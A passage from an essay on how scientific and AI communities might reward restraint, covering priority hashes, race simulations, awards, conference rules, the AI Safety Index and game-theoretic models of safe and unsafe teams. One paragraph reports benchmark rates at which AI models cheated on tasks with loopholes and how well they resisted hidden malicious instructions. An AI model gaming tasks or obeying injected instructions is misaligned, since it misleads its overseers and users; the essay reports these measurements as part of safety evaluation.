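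Vale and Hyman suggest that biologists post a preprint to disclose a result and leave validation to journals and later research. To count as disclosure, the preprint should include all the data, a full description of the methods and a date, and appear somewhere permanent that the field knows about. In an earlier draft, they also wrote that a preprint without the key data or methods should not establish priority.

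A hash would fail this test because it discloses only a date. Their proposal and a hash could work together, though, even if the proposal protects scientists who want to publish as soon as possible and a hash is for those who want to wait. A journal that accepts scooped papers cannot easily tell whether the second team copied the first. If the second team had published a hash before the first paper appeared, it could prove that it already had its result.

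### Which reforms would slow the race?

Leonid Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan tested several reforms by simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021). Each simulated scientist chooses how much data to collect before publishing. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but takes longer, so a rival is more likely to finish first. New scientists tend to copy the most successful ones, so successful strategies spread over many generations.

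In a post about the research, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin reports that rewards for being first led to smaller and less reliable studies, that stronger competition made this worse, and that scoop protection led to larger studies. Similarly, scientists in Hill and Stein's model work longer when the two teams share the credit more evenly.

The simulated scientists also did better research when every study required a lot of preparation, such as registering a plan in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful study takes ten weeks and is three times as likely to produce a publishable result as a sloppy study that takes two. A scientist can do five sloppy studies in the time one careful study takes, so sloppy work yields more publishable results on average. If every study first needs four weeks of preparation, the careful one takes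 14 weeks and the sloppy one takes six. The scientist can then do only 2.3 sloppy studies in the time one careful study takes, so careful work yields more.

Many scientists want journals to publish more negative results, meaning studies that find no effect. In the simulation, larger rewards for negative results also made research worse, because scientists earned the same reward however small the study was, and small studies often miss real effects. Journals could avoid this problem by checking the size of the study first.

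One reviewer thought the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". This is a fair criticism of the finding that racing harms quality, but the effect of rewarding negative results surprised the researchers. The simulation measures reliability, so it cannot show whether scoop protection would make scientists more careful with dangerous work. Tiokhin calls scoop protection helpful but "no panacea" in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*.

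### Where these tools stop working

A scientist can seal a result only after obtaining it. When Berg decided not to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, he had a plan but no result, and a hash of the plan would not have made him the first to clone a gene. An AI company faces the same problem if it decides not to train a dangerous model. If it trains the model and delays only the paper, it may keep the credit, but the model will still exist, and someone could steal or misuse it.

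Secrecy also wastes effort, because other researchers may spend months on a problem that someone has already solved. Even within Anthropic's programme, many reported findings duplicated one another. Announcing the subject of a result, as Project Zero does, could reduce this waste, but it also shows rivals and attackers where to look. OpenAI, for example, started work on the Millennium problems after hearing only a rumour.

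If scientists always gave full credit to the earliest sealed date, a researcher could hoard results for years and then claim priority over people who had published in good faith. A field could prevent this by honouring a sealed date only if the researcher publishes within a fixed time, such as six months, or an independent committee agrees that publication would be dangerous.

These tools offer less to AI companies than to scientists, because companies earn much of their credit from products. A journal can decide to treat two papers as simultaneous, but nobody can make customers do the same for two chatbots. Google published early papers on chatbots but did not get the credit that went to ChatGPT.

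Companies can also delay papers for reasons unrelated to safety. Seven current and former researchers told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper reported that the company wanted to keep its competitive edge. Besides the six-month embargo on strategic papers, the researchers described a tougher review in which a researcher often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One of them said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

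One Google DeepMind employee said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act against OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers and said it gives other companies time to fix a flaw before it publishes. Outsiders can check a claim like this more easily when there is a public deadline and a patch to wait for. A strategic paper has neither, so outsiders can't tell whether a six-month delay was for safety or for profit.

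These delays also hurt the researchers, one of whom told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer. A hash could protect a researcher's claim to credit during an embargo, but only if her employer let her publish the hash and, later, the paper.

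## Can a community reward restraint itself?

A scientist who decides not to make a dangerous discovery has no result to claim credit for, so she gains standing only if others value the decision itself. Several organisations have tried to recognise such restraint through awards, contest prizes, conference rules and public ratings of AI companies.

### Awards for preventing harm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, gives $50,000 to people who made the world much better without getting much recognition at the time. Its *Future of Life Award* page lists 24 recipients from 2017 to 2024.

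Only the first two recipients of the Future of Life Award were honoured for refusing to do something. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in 1983, judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Most of the others were honoured for achievements such as helping to eradicate smallpox or protect the ozone layer. None of the recipients was honoured for giving up a scientific discovery.

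The awards to Arkhipov and Petrov came 55 and 35 years after their decisions, after both men had died. Awards that late can influence other people only by example. Jin and colleagues found that research topics grew more after prizes for recent work than after prizes for older work, so an earlier award might have more influence. No known study has tested whether the award to Arkhipov and Petrov has changed anyone's decisions.

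The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to win a major prize after leaving a dangerous project. He left the American bomb project in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up its own. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the disarmament meetings he had helped found. The committee cited their efforts against nuclear weapons, so the prize rewarded his decades of campaigning more than his decision to leave.

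### Contests and conferences

A contest can reward care sooner. In iGEM, a yearly competition that grew out of a 2003 course at MIT, student teams engineer living organisms and compete for medals and prizes, which in recent years have included one for work on safety and security. The organisers also review each team's safety plans, require permission for riskier organisms, and forbid teams to release what they make outside the laboratory.

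The rules apply to every team, so nobody gains an advantage by being the only careless one. The prize lets students earn recognition for careful work at the same event where they show off what they have built. But it goes to a team with a good safety project, so a team can't win it by dropping an exciting project that was dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured whether the prize changes what teams choose to build.

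AI conferences have mostly relied on asking authors questions. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement on wider effects that it had asked authors to write the year before with a checklist. The 2025 version asked about possible harms to society and safeguards for releasing models or data that people could easily misuse. Authors had to complete the checklist, but they could answer "no" and explain why. They could also keep their code private unless it was central to the paper. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, and offers a standard sentence to authors who see nothing worth highlighting.

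Such rules may lead some authors to think about harm, and the rule on code removes one penalty for holding back. But they give no credit for restraint, because a researcher who drops a project never submits a paper.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits, came closer to proposing a reward in its 2021 advice, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommended that research leaders commend people who identify harmful consequences of their work, and that they review those consequences early in a project. Early review makes restraint easier because a researcher who has just started has less to give up than one with a finished result. The advice was not binding, though, and an employer's praise does not help a researcher much if other employers judge researchers only by their papers.

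### Grading the companies

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. It used public documents, test results, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered.

Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew, judging companies against fixed standards and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

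| Company | Grade in late 2025 | Grade in July 2026 | Score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Of the eight companies it had graded before, one improved and four did worse. The two editions are not exactly comparable, because the institute added indicators on military use and harmful incidents, and one expert was new. OpenAI also missed a C+ by only 0.02.

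The best evidence that the Index has an effect is Meta, which published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But European and American laws were about to require such frameworks, and several other companies expanded theirs at the same time. The pressure also has limits, since xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the erosion would have been worse without the Index, because they have no similar ungraded companies for comparison.

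The Index also rewards restraint only weakly. The reviewers criticised the broken pause promises, but no indicator specifically credits a company for delaying a model. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company can raise its grade by publishing documents while it trains new models at full speed. One of the ten is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Both have some bearing on safety, but they let a company earn part of its grade by agreeing or cooperating with the institute.

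### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on companies copying one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Some copying has clearly happened. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul that same May, sixteen companies promised to publish one, so reputation may have been only part of why companies adopted them.

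The companies' later retreat suggests that standards can also fall together. Some of their weakened promises to pause now depend on what competitors do. If companies only need to look safer than their rivals, each can lower its standards when the others do and keep its place in the ranking.

Independent tests may give companies a safety credential that is harder to fake. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes this will start a race to the top. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8 percent of tasks that offered a loophole, compared with 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's newer models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read, so each company can advertise the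 test on which it did better. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and Gray Swan developed some new benchmarks with Nvidia.

Customers want models that don't cheat and are hard to hijack, so companies have a commercial reason to compete on these tests. But Gray Swan cannot score a model that a company never built, and a company earns no place on the list by holding one back.

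Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest a different first step that a company could take alone. The company would publish who has the power to stop a model, since when, how often a challenge has changed a decision, and whether anyone has used or tested the stop under outside observation. This would reveal nothing useful to competitors about its technology. The paper examines fifty older safeguards, such as football referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This finding is encouraging, but the sample leaves out rules that one party adopted and nobody copied.

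### Rewards or penalties between rivals

Companies could also reward careful rivals or penalise careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models both. In the model, pairs of teams race towards a large prize. A safe team takes precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of losing all its gains in a disaster. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

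If the prize is large enough, the smaller gains and losses along the way hardly matter. The average earnings below are in units of the prize divided by the time a safe team needs to reach it.

| Pair of teams | A safe team earns | An unsafe team earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1/2 | – |
| Both unsafe | – | (1 − p)s/2 |
| One of each | 0 | (1 − p)s |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, which means

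p > 1 − 1/s

But safe behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1/2 + 0 to be more than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two limits, all the teams would be better off if they were all safe, but copying the most successful strategy leads them to take risks.

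In the model, a safe team can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to cooperate with it. Or it can reward a safe rival by speeding it up with staff or knowledge. Both cost the team some of its own speed. If it gives up speed a to add speed b to its rival, the second limit becomes

p > 1 − (1 + b − a)/(3s)

With a = 1.5 and b = 3, the limit drops from 78 to 44 percent. If b is no larger than a, the reward does not help. Penalties can work under looser conditions, even if they slow the careful team as much as the careless one. If they are strong enough to halt both teams, safe behaviour wins throughout the range from 33 to 78 percent.

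Another weakness of rewards is that a safe team does better by accepting help without giving any, so generous teams remain rare, although they make it easier for other safe teams to spread. Penalties can suppress fast work even when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk and strong penalties when it is clearly high.

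That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the team that causes it, which suits ordinary products better than catastrophes. If a disaster also harmed the public, fewer risks would be worth taking, and too much caution would be less of a worry than too little. The reward in the model is also practical help rather than praise. It makes careful teams faster, so it could help one of them win, but it would not slow the whole field.

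### Journalists and customers

Bad publicity is another kind of penalty. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, modelled four groups: developers, regulators, users, and commentators such as journalists. A commentator can investigate a developer at a cost c, which makes the resulting recommendation correct, or save the money and guess. A guess is wrong with probability p. Commentators gain reputation b for a correct recommendation and lose d for a wrong one. If a share y of users follow their advice, investigating pays when

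y × p × (b + d) > c

For example, suppose all users follow the advice, half of all guesses are wrong, b is 5 and d is 1. An investigation is then worth up to 3, so a commentator will give up 0.5 for it but not 5.

When commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products. Developers then build safe ones as long as the extra cost is less than the sales are worth, even if regulators do nothing. When investigating is expensive and commentators have little reputation at stake, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe AI spreads. If commentators investigate regulators instead of developers, effective regulation is still necessary. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles. The results were similar in several ways, but this is not much evidence about people.

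In a follow-up, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, removed the regulators. Users could pay for a careful outlet that was right with probability q, or follow a free one that guessed. Under their assumptions, if everyone follows the careful outlet, a developer gains by building safely only when

(2q − 1) × value of a sale > extra cost of safety

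If safety costs 40 percent of what a sale brings in, the outlet must be right more than 70 percent of the time. Safe development can also collapse if the careful outlet charges users too much.

Publicity sometimes changes a company's behaviour. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that in 2024, after an investigation by the news site Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that kept departing employees from criticising it. But in the models, an unsafe product harms the people who choose to use it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. Customers therefore gain little protection by choosing the more careful company, and they may prefer the one with the better AI model.

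The Future of Life Institute also helped fund the work by Han and by Balabanova. Much of what is known about rewarding restraint therefore depends on one organisation's money and interests.

### What a delay costs in credit

How large would a reward have to be? Someone who cares only about credit should wait if

R > L × (w − s)

Here R is the reward for waiting, L is the chance of losing first place during the delay, and w and s are the winner's and runner-up's shares of the credit. The difference, w − s, is the priority premium. R, w and s are in points, with 100 points of credit to divide.

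Epoch AI keeps an index of how capable AI models are overall. It found that the lead on this index lasted a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. If that works like a half-life, so that half of all remaining leads end every seven weeks, the chance of losing first place in t weeks is

L = 1 − 2^(−t/7)

The table gives the smallest reward that would make a delay worthwhile. The first split was measured in structural biology, and the second is the one structural biologists expect.

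| Delay | Chance of losing first place | Reward needed at 56/44 | Reward needed at 71/29 | Reward needed if the winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9% | 1 point | 4 points | 9 points |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 4 points | 14 points | 33 points |
| 6 weeks | 45% | 5 points | 19 points | 45 points |
| 14 weeks | 75% | 9 points | 32 points | 75 points |

In this example, someone who waits fourteen weeks under the measured split loses about as much credit as someone who waits one week when the winner takes all. People therefore lose less credit by holding back in a field that shares credit more evenly, whether or not the field also gives awards. People who overestimate the extra credit for being first will demand a larger reward for waiting than they need.

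Nobody has measured how the public divides credit between two AI models, so the split could be very different from the one for protein structures. The half-life is also an assumption, and a large lead probably lasts longer than a small one. A company that delays a release also loses money. If a four-week delay costs it $100 million in sales, a reward worth four points of credit makes up for the lost prestige but not the lost sales.

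### Objections

No one can prove that a withheld model would have caused a disaster, but a reviewer can check whether the company had the model, what its staff knew about the danger, and whether it really waited. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The reviewer could then judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time without knowing what would otherwise have happened.

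A harder problem is that idle or incompetent people could claim credit for restraint, since anyone can announce that they have chosen not to build superintelligence. Requiring proof of ability would exclude most of them, and a company with a finished model can provide that proof by letting evaluators test it. But if only finished work counts, a scientist has to make the dangerous thing before she can get credit for withholding it. To reward people who stop earlier, a community has to accept weaker evidence, such as a funded project, trained staff or a record of closely related results. Kate Adamala could show that she had been working towards a mirror cell before she gave it up.

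Generous rewards could also tempt people to start dangerous projects in order to stop them. Carbon markets created a similar incentive when they paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that Russian plants had produced more of this kind of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. A reward for restraint should therefore be smaller than the cost of starting a project just to abandon it, or go only to people who began before the danger was known.

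Ratings encourage a different kind of cheating. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors and hospitals avoided the sickest patients, whose results got worse. An AI company could also improve its grade by publishing good documents or choosing favourable tests. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. That is a serious weakness, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

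Outside testers with secret test questions and access to internal records would make cheating harder. Grades based on expert judgment, as in the AI Safety Index, are also harder to game than a fixed formula, but they give a company less idea how to improve, and outsiders cannot reproduce them. Some numbers should never be scored, such as how many projects a company has stopped, since the company could raise that number by starting a few hopeless projects and stopping them.

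The rewards for restraint are also small compared with the money at stake. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million, 5,000 times the $50,000 Future of Life Award. No plausible award will persuade a company to give up a product worth billions. But an award can be useful even if it changes only close decisions, such as whether to spend another month on testing. Recognition probably matters more to individual scientists, whose careers depend on reputation, and it can influence companies indirectly if engineers prefer careful employers. Even so, it is more likely to delay a project by weeks than to stop it for good.

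The remaining objection, replaceability, is that others will develop the capability anyway. The seven-week figure suggests that leading AI companies often have close rivals, which strengthens this objection and makes a delay riskier. A short delay can still be useful if the company spends it fixing a fault in its own model, but it cannot hold back a capability for long. A reward would do more if it went to groups of rivals who agree to wait together. If half of a leader's rivals join, and each rival was equally likely to overtake it, the half-life of the lead doubles from seven weeks to fourteen, and the chance of losing first place during a four-week delay falls from 33 to 18 percent. If all of them join and keep the agreement, the chance falls to zero.

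### What a workable reward needs

These replies lead to four conditions for rewarding restraint. Recipients must prove that they could have developed the capability, because otherwise they had no first place to give up. They must lose something significant by waiting, or the reward goes to people who would have waited anyway. An outsider must check both claims. Rivals should be held to the same restraint, since otherwise the reward has to grow with every competitor who might take first place.

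| Scheme | Proof of ability | Real cost | Outside checking | Rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Award | Yes for Arkhipov and Petrov | Yes for both | Yes, decades later | No |
| iGEM safety prize and rules | Yes, teams present their work | Usually small | Yes, by judges and safety reviewers | Yes, within the contest |
| NeurIPS checklist | Yes, a finished paper | Usually small | Partly, by reviewers | Yes, within the conference |
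| AI Safety Index | Yes, mostly leading developers | Not required | Partly, from what companies disclose | No |
| Race to the top | Usually | Varies | Only where evaluators have access | No |

None of these schemes meets all four conditions for an important decision. The ones that bind rivals cover small sacrifices within a single event, and the award that honoured a large sacrifice came decades late. An AI scheme that met all four would probably include both embedded evaluators, who could confirm that a company had a model and held it back, and an agreement among rivals to wait too.

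Breit's wartime committee came closest to rewarding restraint. It promised later credit to physicists who withheld finished papers, and it asked their American rivals to withhold theirs too. But the credit was only for keeping papers secret, and the physicists went on making plutonium.
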